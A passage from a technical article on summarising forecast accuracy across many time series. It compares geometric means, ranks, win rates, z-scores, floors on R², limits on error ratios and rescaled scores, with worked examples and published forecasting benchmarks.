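| Previous value as baseline | 8 | 8 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Mean R² ranks P first with one baseline and Q first with the other, although their forecasts are the same in both rows. The geometric mean ties them both times. Fleming and Wallace argued for the geometric mean in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), a paper about computer benchmarks. They showed that taking the arithmetic mean of normalised results, as many published comparisons had done, leads to mistaken conclusions.

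### Rare disasters and perfect forecasts

A geometric mean can hide very large errors on a few series. Suppose a model's error ratio is 0.9 on 99 series and 100 on one. The geometric mean is 0.94, so the model seems to have about 6% less squared error than the baseline, but its mean R² is −0.89. Model C in the four-series table is a similar case. Its geometric mean of 0.71 is the best of the three, although its squared error is 2.5 times the baseline's on half the series. Someone who relies on the forecast for every series, such as a hospital ordering many different drugs, should look at the worst scores separately.

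A single perfect forecast has an error ratio of 0, which makes the geometric mean 0, so the model gets the best possible result however badly it does on the other series. A nearly perfect forecast has a similar but weaker effect. With ten series, lowering one error ratio from 1 to 0.000001 cuts the geometric mean by 75%. The series where this is possible are often the ones that hardly change.

Perfect forecasts occur in data from computer systems, where a reading may stay the same for hours. *This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, 2025) introduces BOOM, a benchmark of 2,807 series from such systems at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software. BOOM uses MASE and CRPS instead of R². MASE is the mean absolute error divided by that of a seasonal naive forecast on the training data. CRPS extends the absolute error to forecasts that give a probability for each possible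 value. For both measures, BOOM divides a model's result by that of a seasonal naive forecast on the test data.

Cohen and colleagues combine the results with a shifted geometric mean, which adds 0.00001 to every value before taking logarithms. The shift prevents a single zero from making the whole result zero, but a zero still has a large effect. Suppose two models each have a ratio of 0.7 on 99 series, and on the last series one has a ratio of exactly 0 and the other has 0.001. Few users would notice the difference on that last series, but the shifted geometric means are 0.626 and 0.656, a gap of almost 5%. A larger shift would narrow the gap.

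The shift doesn't help when the seasonal naive forecast has no error, because the ratio's denominator is then zero. BOOM puts these series in a separate group, scores them with plain absolute error and CRPS, and combines the scores with an arithmetic mean. Toto, Datadog's own model, had the lowest CRPS on the main group (0.375, against 0.428 for the next best) but the second highest of ten models on the separate group of nearly constant series (0.025, against 0.003 for the best). Cohen and colleagues found that Toto's ranges of likely values were too wide for at least some flat series, and suspect that the many large anomalies in its training data caused this.

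### The level at which to take the ratio

When a dataset contains many series, benchmark designers must also decide whether to combine the errors before or after dividing by the baseline's error. Suppose the baseline's errors on two series are 10 and 1, and the model's are 5 and 2. Adding the errors first gives 7 / 11 = 0.64, a clear improvement on the baseline. Dividing first gives ratios of 0.5 and 2, whose geometric mean is 1, so there is no improvement.

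Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches in TIME, a benchmark of 98 forecasting tasks drawn from 50 datasets. They compared 12 foundation models, which are trained on many series and then applied to new ones without further training. For the main ranking, they average a model's errors within each task, divide by the seasonal naive forecast's average error, and take the geometric mean over the 98 tasks. They chose the geometric mean because it is less sensitive to outliers than the arithmetic mean, equal proportional gains and losses cancel, and a score of 1 still means the model matches the baseline.

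Qiao and colleagues also computed a ratio for each series and grouped the series by features such as trend and seasonality. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 took the first two places in most groups, as they did overall, but the order of the other models varied. For example, Toto came third on series whose statistical properties shift over time and sixth on stable ones. The researchers found that the level of aggregation significantly affects the rankings, and they regard the best level as an open question.

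Averaging scores within each task first gives large and small datasets equal weight. Averaging over all series directly lets a dataset with thousands of series outweigh the rest. The better choice depends on whether a user's data will resemble a typical dataset or a typical series.

### Ranks and win rates

Ranks need no baseline and work with any error measure, even when a series is flat or a forecast is perfect. But they don't reflect how large the differences between models are. In the four-series table, A's average rank would be the same if its score of −4 were −1.6 or −4,000.

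A win rate is the share of a model's head-to-head comparisons that it wins, counting each rival on each series as one comparison. A wins four of its eight, so its win rate is 0.5. B's is 0.375 and C's is 0.625. These figures add nothing to the average ranks. If there are M models, all scored on every series without ties, then

win rate = (M − average rank) / (M − 1)

*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures. Its benchmark collects new public data, such as river levels, air quality and bitcoin prices, and scores forecasts made before the outcomes were known. Averaging RMSE over the ten datasets would be a poor summary. Chronos-2's RMSE is 0.3 for a tide gauge and 484 for bitcoin's price, so bitcoin would make up 91% of the total.

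Among the 12 models, TimesFM-2.5 had the best average rank by RMSE (3.30) but came ninth by CRPS (9.20). Moirai-2.0 came first by CRPS (2.30). Its average rank by RMSE was 4.70, which gives a win rate of (12 − 4.70) / 11 = 0.66 under the formula, matching the published figure.

Average ranks leave out how much models' errors differ. Chronos-2 had a better average rank than Moirai-2.0 (3.80 versus 4.70), but the geometric means of their published RMSEs across the ten datasets differ by less than 1%. Moirai-2.0 had the lower error on only three datasets, though by wide margins. Its RMSE for wave height was about a third of Chronos-2's.

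LiveHouse-TS also rates models with Elo, the chess rating system, treating each comparison as a match. Beating a strong opponent raises a model's rating more than beating a weak one. By RMSE, Moirai-2.0 has a higher Elo rating than TiRex (1,218 against 1,194), although TiRex has the better average rank and win rate. If every pair of models is compared equally often, ratings fitted to all the matches at once would rank the models in the same order as their win rates. The difference probably comes from updating the ratings one match at a time, which makes them depend on the order of the matches.

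### How the other models affect a rank

Adding or removing other models can change a model's average rank. In the four-series table, C's average rank is better than B's, 1.75 against 2.25. Without A, B and C each rank first on two series and tie at 1.5.

Adding models can change which model has the best average rank. Suppose we add two copies of A, each scoring slightly lower than A on every series. A still ranks second, second, first and third, so its average rank stays at 2.0. On series 3, C now ranks below both copies and drops from third to fifth, which raises its average rank to 2.25. A now has the best average, although no score of A or C has changed. Real benchmarks often include several sizes of the same model, which can have this effect.

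Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, warn readers not to compare ranks between their tables for this reason. They follow GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark with 97 test cases, which combines errors with a geometric mean and ranks with an arithmetic mean. The two summaries can disagree on GIFT-Eval too. In results from Cohen and colleagues (2025), the model TEMPO had a slightly lower geometric mean CRPS than Toto (0.434 against 0.437), but a much worse average rank (8.9 against 5.5).

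On BOOM, the statistical method Auto-ETS had a better average rank than Auto-Theta (11.7 against 12.5), although its geometric mean CRPS was almost twice as high (1.98 against 1.02). Auto-ETS probably did slightly better on most series but had very large errors on some. Choosing by rank alone would therefore favor the riskier method.

### Scores that keep some of the size

A z-score is a compromise between ranks and raw scores. For each dataset, it is a model's score minus the average score of all the models, divided by the standard deviation of those scores. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) averages z-scores over 101 datasets and compares the resulting order of models with their order by average rank. The correlation between the two was about 0.97. The paper mostly tests strong models on ordinary datasets, so the agreement may be weaker where some models fail badly.

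In the four-series table, the average z-scores are −0.11 for A, −0.20 for B and 0.31 for C, the same order as the average ranks. A's score of −4 becomes a z-score of −1.31. Among three models, a z-score can't fall below −√2, or about −1.41, so even a score of −4,000 would lower A's z-score only slightly. It would also give B and C almost the same z-score on that series, despite their very different R² scores of 0 and −1.5. Using z-scores therefore limits the effect of one very bad score, but it also hides differences between the other models.

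### Testing whether the order is stable

A benchmark's series are a sample, and a different sample might have produced a different winner. Landsgesell and colleagues test whether differences in average rank are larger than chance would explain. They first average each model's scores over the folds of a dataset, because folds of the same data are not independent. For R², computing one score from the pooled folds would be safer than averaging the fold scores, though with test folds of up to 600 cases the difference should usually be small.

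A bootstrap over series also works with any of the summaries. Each draw picks series at random with replacement and scores both models on them, and the analyst counts how often the models' order changes. When Wen, Gifford and colleagues did this with the test cases of GIFT-Eval, they could not distinguish their model from the leading ones, because the 95% intervals for the ratios of the geometric means all included 1.

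With only four series, such a test would show that the order of A, B and C is very uncertain. About 32% of draws, (3/4)⁴, leave out series 4, and in those draws A has a better mean than B.

Publishing the score for every series lets readers calculate the summary that suits their use. For large collections, Koumar and colleagues recommend plotting the distribution of scores for each model. A column counting negative scores is also useful. A has one negative score, B has none and C has two.

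## Clipping extreme values before averaging

A single score of −74 can outweigh dozens of good ones in an average. Many benchmark designers therefore clip scores, replacing every value beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. With a floor of −1, a score of −4 becomes −1 and a score of 0.5 stays 0.5. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, call this Winsorizing. They prefer it in one respect to trimming, which discards extreme values, because a clipped value still counts as very high or very low.

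The effect of clipping depends on which values are clipped. Clipping the forecasts can make them more accurate. Clipping the observations or the errors can change which forecast is best. Clipping the scores leaves the forecasts and their errors unchanged but can change how models compare.

### Clipping forecasts

A forecaster can clip forecasts in advance, using only what is already known. Take the earlier example of 100 good forecasts and one forecast of 30 where the observation was 0, which together have an R² of −8.1. If all the training observations lay between −1 and 1, a forecaster might limit forecasts to between −2 and 2. Clipping the 30 to 2 would reduce the sum of squared errors from 910 to about 14 and raise R² to 0.86.

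The same rule can also lower the score of a good forecast. In the example where the observation really was 30 and the model forecast 25, limiting the forecast to 2 lowers R² from 0.87 to 0.11. A limit based on past values removes absurd forecasts, but also correct forecasts of events that have never happened before.

Campbell and Thompson used investment theory to set a limit on their stock-return forecasts. They forecast returns above the interest rate, and few investors would hold shares if they expected to earn less than that rate, so Campbell and Thompson replaced every negative forecast with zero. The table shows monthly R² scores against the historical average return.

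| Predictor | Unrestricted forecasts | Negative forecasts set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption relative to wealth | −1.36% | 0.27% |
| Dividends relative to prices | −0.65% | 0.07% |
| Book value relative to market value | −0.43% | 0.00% |
| Long-term bond yield | −0.19% | 0.20% |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.52% | 0.57% |
| Long-term minus short-term interest rate | 0.46% | 0.45% |
| Smoothed return on equity | −0.93% | −0.93% |

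These improvements are real because the forecasts themselves became more accurate. For the dividend predictor, the limit took effect at times in the 1960s and 1990s, when share prices were unusually high relative to dividends and the regression produced lower forecasts than ever before.

Let f be a negative forecast and r the return that followed. Clipping f to zero changes the squared error from (r − f)² to r², which is smaller whenever r is above f / 2. After a forecast of −1%, zero is the better forecast unless the return is below −0.5%. If the true expected return is never negative, clipping lowers the expected squared error every time it takes effect. It can still raise the error in a particular sample if the market fell sharply in the months when forecasts were clipped. Campbell and Thompson's table contains small exceptions to their claim that the restrictions never worsen the results,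 such as the drop in R² from 0.46% to 0.45%.

The exceptions are larger in a different period. *Campbell and Thompson Restriction*, a blog post (Cabrera, 2021), lists scores for 14 predictors from 1957 to 2010, with and without the restrictions, which also rule out regression slopes of the wrong sign. The restrictions raised eleven scores and increased the number above zero from two to six. But they lowered the score for stock variance from 0.32% to 0.15%, moving it from first place to joint fourth, and the score for the default return spread from −0.01% to −0.16%.

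Clipping can also help when averaging forecasts from several sources. If five forecasters say 10, 11, 12, 13 and 40, the mean is 17.2. Raising the lowest value to 11 and lowering the highest to 13 gives a mean of 12. Jose and Winkler (2008) found that such averages were slightly more accurate than plain means on their data and carried less risk of large errors. They suggest clipping 15% to 45% of the forecasts.

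Limits on forecasts have to come from theory or earlier data. If someone caps the forecasts at 18 because no test observation exceeded 18, they are using the test data to improve the score.

### Clipping observations or errors

Clipping an observation changes the value that forecasts are scored against. Suppose the observation of 30 in the last example comes from a river in flood and the other 100 come from ordinary days. The model that forecast 25 for the flood scores 0.87, and a model that always forecasts 0 scores −0.01. If an analyst reduces the flood value to 3 because it looks like an outlier, the first model's score falls to −4.4 and the second's rises to about 0.

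Changing an observation makes sense when it is a recording mistake, which Armstrong and Collopy name as one source of extreme errors. The best remedy for such a mistake is to correct or remove the value by a rule that doesn't depend on any model's forecasts. *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of health data from phones and watches, removes physiologically impossible readings before any model uses the data. Clipping extreme values only in the training data is different because it is part of building a model and leaves the test observations unchanged.

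Clipping the errors limits how much any one miss can count and can change which forecast is best. For the observations 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, the constant forecast with the smallest squared error is the mean, 1.43. If each squared error is capped at 1, the best constant is 1.17, because moving the forecast slightly closer to 3 no longer reduces the error counted for that observation.

Capping the errors of both the forecast and the mean at 1 raises the score for always forecasting 1 on these observations from −0.35 to 0.11. The higher score is correct when a miss of 2 is no worse than a miss of 1, but it is misleading for a shop that has to order enough stock for all seven days.

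### What a floor on the scores does

The next table shows the effect of applying floors to the R² scores of the invented models A, B and C. Before clipping, A scored 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and −4 on the four series, B scored 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and C scored 0.8, 0.8, −1.5 and −1.5.

| Floor | Mean R², A | Mean R², B | Mean R², C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.65 | 0.125 | −0.35 | B, C, A |
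| −1 | 0.10 | 0.125 | −0.10 | B, A, C |
| −0.75 | 0.16 | 0.125 | 0.025 | A, B, C |
| −0.5 | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.15 | A, C, B |
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.40 | C, A, B |

The same forecasts produce five different rankings under five different floors. Model B ranks first with any floor below −0.9, A with a floor between −0.9 and −0.2, and C with a floor between −0.2 and 0. Anyone who picks the floor after seeing the scores can therefore make any of the three models rank first.

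The order changes because a floor raises the means by different amounts. When the floor is between −1 and 0, raising it by 0.1 adds 0.025 to A's mean, because one of A's four scores is at the floor, and 0.05 to C's mean, because two of C's four scores are. B's mean doesn't change, because none of its scores are at the floor.

A floor limits how much a bad score can lower the average but doesn't change how much a good score raises it. With a floor of 0, C's two scores of −1.5 count as 0, and its two scores of 0.8 stay the same.

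A floor also gives the same score to every forecast at or below it. On series 4, A has five times the baseline's squared error, C has 2.5 times and B matches the baseline. With a floor of 0, all three score 0, even though B's forecast is much better. If A's developers cut its squared error on that series from 5 times to 1.1 times the baseline's, its mean R² would rise by 0.975 without a floor and would not change with a floor of 0.

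These ties can also affect other summaries, such as average rank. C has a better average rank than A on the original scores (1.75 against 2.0), but after clipping at 0 both have 1.75. Ranks already limit the effect of a very bad score, so it is better to calculate them from the original scores.

A floor on R² limits how much error can count against a model, because the ratio of the model's squared error to the baseline's is 1 minus R². With a floor of 0, no model can score worse than the baseline. A floor of −1 caps the counted squared error at twice the baseline's, which corresponds to 1.41 times its RMSE. A floor of −10, which a benchmark of internet traffic uses, caps it at 11 times the baseline's squared error, or 3.3 times its RMSE.

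### Why a floor rewards gambling

Suppose a cautious model always scores 0.30, while a bold one has an even chance of scoring 0.8 or −1.5 on each series. The bold model averages −0.35, so the cautious one is better. After clipping at 0, the bold model averages 0.40 and wins, and this average would be the same if its failures scored −1,500 instead of −1.5. It would still tie with the cautious model if it failed on 62.5% of the series. With the original even odds, the cautious model wins again if the floor is below −0.2.

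Other risky forecasts raise the average clipped score even with much lower floors. Suppose a series stands at 14 and is equally likely to rise by 1 at each of the next five steps or fall by 1 at each. A flat forecast of 14 has the smallest expected squared error. Its sum of squared errors is 55 and the total sum of squares (SST) is 10 in both cases, so it always scores −4.5. A model that always forecasts the rise scores 1 when it is right. When it is wrong, its errors are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and it scores −21.

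| Floor | Flat forecast of 14 | Always forecasting the rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.5 | −10 |
| −10 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two forecasts tie at a floor of −10, and the reckless one scores higher at any higher floor. So a low floor such as −10 doesn't always remove the incentive to make reckless forecasts, particularly on short trending series, where even a sensible forecast can score far below zero against the test-period mean.

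Developers who try many settings and keep the one with the best clipped average on a validation set will tend to select models whose forecasts are too extreme, even if they don't intend to. They can avoid this by tuning on an unclipped error measure, even if the published benchmark clips its scores.

### The case for a floor

Without clipping, one nearly flat series can determine which model ranks first in a benchmark. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on 99 series and −74 on one that barely moves. Its mean is 0.15, so a model that scores 0.2 on every series beats it. With scores clipped at −1, the means are 0.88 and 0.2, which describe the two models much better.

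In the earlier flat-series example, the same small errors scored −74 or −7,499, depending on how much the observations varied. Hardly anyone would care about the difference, so clipping both scores to the same floor loses little useful information. A floor of 0 also removes the jump in scikit-learn's score when a nearly flat series becomes completely flat.

A few series can also dominate comparisons that use other measures. Armstrong and Collopy cite Chris Chatfield's re-examination of the M-competition, a contest between forecasting methods on 1,001 series. Five of those series largely determined the ranking by RMSE. They dominated because of their scale, whereas the flattest series have the most influence on a mean of R² scores, but both results are a poor guide to which method usually works.

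Floors of −1 and 0 have natural interpretations. Forecasts with the right mean and spread but no correlation with the observations score about −1, so a floor of −1 treats all worse forecasts as equally bad. A floor of 0 suits a forecaster who would replace a failing model with the baseline, but the forecaster would need to know in advance both where the model will fail and what the baseline is. The test-period mean can't be computed until the test period ends, so a floor of 0 relative to that mean credits models with a fallback that no forecaster had.

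When flat series are the only problem, scoring them separately is often better than clipping. A benchmark designer can decide beforehand to use RMSE for any series whose standard deviation is smaller than any error that matters in practice, and to leave those series out of the R² average. This rule depends only on the observations, so it removes the same series for every model, and bad forecasts on the remaining series still count in full. The designer still has to choose a threshold, and a single very inaccurate forecast on an ordinary series can still produce a very low score.

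Clipping is also a poor choice when large errors matter most. Armstrong and Collopy's examples are floods, droughts, power shortages and the cash flow of a financially weak company. If a power company clipped negative scores to 0, a forecast that led to a small shortfall could get the same score as one that led to a blackout.

### Floors of 0 and −1 in published benchmarks

In *DARE-bench*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test AI agents that write code to solve data-science problems, using 6,300 tasks built from public datasets. For regression and forecasting tasks, they clip R² to the range from 0 to 1. This only changes negative scores, which become 0, since R² can't exceed 1. The F1 score they use for classification tasks has the same range, which makes results from the different kinds of task easier to compare.

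Clipping scores at 0 makes low averages hard to interpret, because models that a user would judge very differently can have the same average. On forecasting tasks where the test data contain only the dates and the names of the series, OpenAI's o4-mini averaged between 6.7 and 11.0 out of 100, depending on how many steps and how much time it had. An average of 10 could mean that the model scored about 0.10 on every task. It could also mean that the model was almost perfect on one task in ten and worse than predicting the mean on the rest, whether slightly or by a factor of a thousand.

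DARE-bench also supplies tasks for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. If the reward had a floor of 0, scores of −5 and −0.1 would receive the same reward, so a model that starts far below zero would get no signal that it is improving.

*AEF-Econ* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines satellite data with information such as population, night lights and shop locations to produce compact numerical descriptions of places in 36 Chinese cities. It then tests how well a simple linear model can predict 14 quantities, including building height and house prices, from these descriptions. The overall score is the mean of the 14 R² scores after any score below −1 is raised to −1.

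The hardest test groups the cities into five tiers by economic importance, and the linear model predicts each tier after training on the other four. In one configuration, the R² for house prices was −14.439. Without the floor, that score would lower the mean of the 14 scores by 1.03, but with the floor it lowers the mean by 0.07. If the other 13 scores averaged 0.7, the mean would be −0.38 without the floor and 0.58 with it.

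Hou and colleagues explain that the floor keeps one extremely low score from dominating the overall score. They chose −1 instead of 0 so that a forecast slightly worse than the mean would still score higher than a complete failure. The best feature of their approach is that they apply the floor only to the overall mean and publish all 14 individual scores unclipped, so anyone can find the failures or recalculate the mean with another floor.

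Even with a floor of −1, one score can move the mean of 14 by up to 2/14, or 0.14. In the same test across tiers, the raw data scored 0.561 with the satellite descriptions and 0.606 without them, although the rank correlation was slightly higher with them (0.852 against 0.830). Hou and colleagues suspect chance fluctuations in individual quantities. The gap of 0.045 corresponds to a total difference of 0.63 across the 14 scores, which one quantity could easily account for.

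The order of clipping and averaging also matters when a score comes from several folds, such as the five tiers. Suppose four folds score 0.8, one scores −14, and scores are clipped at a floor of −1. Averaging first gives −2.16, which is then clipped to −1. Clipping each fold first gives an average of (3.2 − 1) / 5 = 0.44.

### Limits on error ratios

Forecasters clipped error ratios long before machine-learning benchmarks put floors on R². Armstrong and Collopy compared measures of forecast accuracy on 90 annual and 101 quarterly economic series. They recommended the relative absolute error, which divides a method's absolute error by that of a random walk, the forecast that repeats the last value. If the method forecasts 120, the random walk forecasts 105 and the outcome is 115, the ratio is 5/10, or 0.5.

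This ratio becomes very large when the random walk is almost exactly right. Armstrong and Collopy therefore replaced ratios below 0.01 with 0.01 and ratios above 10 with 10. For a single forecast, a ratio of 10 corresponds to an R² of −99 against the random walk, so their upper limit was far looser than a floor of −1. They acknowledged that choosing the proper limits is a problem, and they did not derive theirs from any principle.

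Armstrong and Collopy found that between 2.1% and 4.1% of the ratios for forecasts at a single horizon lay beyond the clipping limits. When they summed the errors over all horizons before dividing, the share fell to 0.3% for annual series and 0.7% for quarterly ones, because a random walk is rarely almost perfect at every horizon. Summing errors before dividing can therefore remove much of the need to clip, as pooling does for folds, but they found that it didn't improve their rankings of methods.

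Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, rejected relative errors as a general measure, noting that these ratios have an undefined mean and infinite variance. They also showed that the ratios fail on ordinary data, including monthly returns on Walt Disney shares and monthly sales of a lubricant. Whenever a series repeats a value, the random walk forecast has no error, so the ratio's denominator is zero.

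When the average of a ratio is infinite, clipping makes it finite, but its value then depends on the limit chosen. Suppose two methods are equally good, with independent, normally distributed errors of the same spread. The average ratio of their absolute errors is infinite without clipping. Clipping the ratios at 10 gives an average of 2.1, clipping at 100 gives 3.6, and clipping at 1,000 gives 5.0.

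The geometric mean works much better here. It is exactly 1 without limits and stays at 1 with limits that are symmetric for ratios, such as 0.1 and 10 or 0.01 and 100. Armstrong and Collopy's limits of 0.01 and 10 are not symmetric, because a method can count as up to 100 times better than the random walk but only 10 times worse. In this example they would lower the geometric mean to 0.94, making an equally good method look 6% better than the random walk. The bias is probably smaller in practice, because two methods usually make similar errors on the same series, so fewer ratios reach the limits.

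Hyndman and Koehler instead proposed MASE, which BOOM and other benchmarks now use. MASE can still become very large if the training data hardly change. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) found in *fev-bench* that this didn't happen in any of their 100 forecasting tasks.

They nevertheless clip when they combine the tasks. For each task, they divide the model's error by that of a seasonal naive forecast and clip the ratio to between 0.01 and 100. The skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean of these ratios. The limits are meant to keep extreme values from having too much influence. With 100 tasks, a ratio at either limit changes the geometric mean by about 5%, while an unclipped ratio of a million would raise it by 15%.

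One of the main advantages of the geometric mean is that its ranking of models doesn't depend on the baseline, but Shchur and colleagues note that this holds only as long as all the ratios stay within the clipping limits. Suppose model P has errors of 1 and 4 on two tasks and model Q has errors of 4 and 1. Without clipping, they tie with any baseline. If the baseline's errors are 200 and 4, P's ratios are 0.005 and 1, and Q's are 0.02 and 0.25. Clipping raises P's 0.005 to the lower limit of 0.01, so P's geometric mean rises from 0.07 to 0.10 while Q's stays at 0.07, and Q wins.

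When a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, Shchur and colleagues give it the seasonal naive forecast's error, so its error ratio on that task is 1. This is reasonable if a user would fall back on a simple forecast when the model fails. But a model can then score higher by crashing on a task than by finishing it with a large error. A model with a ratio of 0.8 on 99 tasks and 3 on the last has a skill score of 0.189, but would get 0.198 if it crashed on the last task. Reports should therefore give the number of failed runs alongside the score.

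### Testing whether the limits matter

Schuetz and colleagues use the same formula and the same limits of 0.01 and 100 in OpenMHC. The benchmark has three parts: predicting people's health and behaviour, filling gaps in sensor readings, and forecasting the next 24 hours. To test whether their choices affected the results, they recalculated the skill scores for each part with three reference models and three pairs of limits: 0.001 and 1,000, 0.01 and 100, and 0.1 and 10. The best model and the top three stayed the same in all 27 combinations.

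The result is reassuring for OpenMHC, but its limits of 0.01 and 100 affected few ratios. They changed none in the prediction part, 1.8% in gap filling and 0.17% in forecasting. In the prediction part, the error is 1 minus a measure such as a correlation, so a ratio could exceed 100 only if the reference model were almost perfect. The leading models were also well ahead in some cases. When models had one day of readings, the best gap-filling model cut the error by 61% and the next best by about 22%.

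The test gives little evidence about a plain mean of R² scores with a floor of 0 or −1, because a geometric mean already reduces the effect of extreme ratios before clipping. Floors that high also affect many more scores. In the table of models A, B and C, a floor of −1 changes three of the twelve scores and the order of the models.

OpenMHC also publishes each model's average rank, which requires neither a reference model nor clipping limits. Comparing the model order by average rank with the order by clipped score is an easy way to check whether the limits affect the result.

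### What to disclose

A paper that reports clipped R² scores should state the floor, the reason for it and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the results. It should also state whether they clipped before or after averaging over folds and what score they gave failed runs.

Readers also need to know what share of each model's scores is at the floor. If 5% of all scores are at the floor, they might come from a few flat series on which every model fails, and the floor then hardly affects the ranking. They might instead come almost entirely from one model that fails often, and that model gains the most from the floor.

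The paper should also rank the models under at least two other choices of floor, including no floor. If the same model wins each time, the choice of floor doesn't matter much. If the winner changes, readers can use the unclipped scores for each series to decide which failures they can tolerate.

For the invented models, a complete note would take only a few lines: "We average R² over four series after raising any score below −1 to −1, which is about what forecasts unrelated to the observations would score. One of A's scores, none of B's and two of C's are at this floor. From best to worst, the models rank B, A, C with this floor, B, C, A without a floor, and C, A, B with a floor of 0."

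## Rescaling R² to a fixed range

Clipping R² at a floor gives the same score to every forecast below it, and researchers have to choose the floor. Rescaling avoids a cut-off by converting each R² score to a fixed range. One method passes R² through a smooth curve, and another scores each model by its position between the worst and best models on the same dataset. Some researchers instead transform the data, usually by taking logarithms, before they compute R². This leaves the score without a lower limit but keeps a few extreme values from dominating it.

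### A smooth curve

The simplest conversion is

normalised score = 1 / (2 − R²) = SST / (SST + SSE)

A perfect forecast gets 1, a forecast that matches the baseline gets 0.5, and the score approaches 0 as the errors grow.

| R² | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −74 | −7,499 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / (2 − R²) | 1 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.013 | 0.0001 |

Hydrologists call this rescaled score the normalised Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. In a poster at a European Geosciences Union conference, J. Nossent and W. Bauwens used a measure of this name to study how a river model's settings affect its output (EGU, 2012). *Streamflow Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification for Water Management* (2024) gives the formula and uses it because a score with no lower limit can cause trouble in software.

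On a single series, the conversion never changes the order of the models, because a higher R² always gives a higher normalised score. It can change their order when scores are averaged across series. On the four-series table, the mean normalised scores are 0.531 for A, 0.534 for B and 0.560 for C, so C ranks first and A last, whereas B ranks first by mean R². C gains because the curve flattens below zero. The gap between R² scores of −4 and −1.5 shrinks to 0.12 after conversion, while the gap between 0.5 and 0.8 becomes 0.17.

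This rescaling also changes the size of differences between good scores, which clipping at a floor does not. A 0.1 increase in R² adds 0.091 to the normalised score if R² starts at 0.9, 0.026 if it starts at 0, and 0.003 if it starts at −4.

The formula gives 0 to any imperfect forecast of a constant series, which is also the value the score approaches as a series gets flatter with SSE unchanged. But scikit-learn's R² for such a forecast is 0 by default, and the formula turns that into 0.5. Computing the score from SSE and SST, or setting force_finite to False, avoids this error.

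Rescaling R² with a smooth curve can still reward guessing a direction. In the earlier example of a series that stands at 14 and then either rises or falls steadily, the flat forecast's R² of −4.5 becomes 0.15. Always forecasting the rise gives an R² of 1 or −21, and the rescaled scores average 0.52. Compared with the flat forecast, it scores 0.85 higher when the series rises and only 0.11 lower when it falls.

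Averaging plain R² over many series also changes which forecast is best, as *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026) explains. Suppose a series has five steps and is equally likely to rise by 1 at every step or by 2 at every step. The expected path rises by 1.5 a step and has the smallest expected squared error. But SST is 10 on the slow path and 40 on the fast one, so squared errors on the slow path count four times as much, and a forecast rising by 1.2 a step has the best average R². The average of 1 / (2 − R²) is highest for a rise of about 1.05 a step, which is close to the slow path's rise of 1.

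The same paper discusses adding a constant to SST to keep scores on flat series from becoming extreme, and notes that this generally changes the best forecast again. With a constant of 10, the best forecast in this example is a rise of 1.29.

### A bounded score on 313 river basins

The same curve appeared earlier on a different scale. Mathevet, Michel and colleagues (2006), in *A bounded version of the Nash-Sutcliffe criterion for better model assessment*, proposed a measure they called C2M:

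C2M = R² / (2 − R²)

The score R²/(2 − R²) runs from −1 to 1 and keeps 0 at 0. It equals twice the normalised score (1/(2 − R²)) minus 1, so averages of the two always rank models in the same order.

Mathevet and colleagues wanted to compare models that predict river flow from rainfall over hundreds of river basins. In a collection that large, some records contain errors or unnoticed human interference, and models fail on those basins. Dropping the basins where some models fail would favour the models used to decide which basins to drop. Comparing medians or other percentiles does not always show which model is better, because one model may lead at the median and another at the tenth percentile.

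They calibrated three models, M1, M2 and M3, on part of each basin's record and tested them on the rest.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest R² | −8.2 | −6.5 | −17.8 |
| Mean R² | 0.557 | 0.529 | 0.385 |
| Median R² | 0.715 | 0.686 | 0.623 |
| Standard deviation of R² | 0.69 | 0.60 | 1.21 |
| Mean C2M | 0.489 | 0.455 | 0.387 |
| Standard deviation of C2M | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The order is M1, M2, M3 by either mean, but C2M separates the models more clearly. The gap between M1 and M3 is about 0.17 standard deviations in R² and 0.34 in C2M. Mathevet and colleagues also drew random samples of 5, 10 and 50 basins, 500 of each size. About 50 basins were enough to tell M3 from the other two models with C2M, but clearly not with R².

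C2M is steadier because it gives failures less weight. This helps when faulty records cause the failures, since they hurt all models alike, but it is a drawback when one model fails in real floods and another doesn't.

C2M lowers positive scores (an R² of 0.5 becomes 0.33), which Mathevet and colleagues also see as a partial answer to the complaint that the mean is too easy to beat. But the conversion doesn't make the mean harder to beat. In the earlier river example, the seasonal average falls from 0.96 to 0.92 and the rainfall model from 0.97 to 0.94, so a forecast without rainfall data still looks excellent.

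### Placing each model between the worst and the best

Benchmarks for tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns like a spreadsheet, often use the results of the competing models as the ends of the scale:

rescaled score = (R² − worst R²) / (best R² − worst R²)

The best model on each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data-science competitions, does this for each competition and budget, using the median of an agent's first five successful runs. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on a model for tabular data, does this for every fold of every dataset and counts the tuned and default versions of a model as two models.

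Rescaling between competitors replaces the fixed reference points of R², the baseline and a perfect forecast, with the competitors' own results. The next table adds an invented model D, which always ranks last because its R² is −10 on every series.

| Series | A | B | C | A, with D included | B, with D included | C, with D included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1 |
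| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.84 | 0 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
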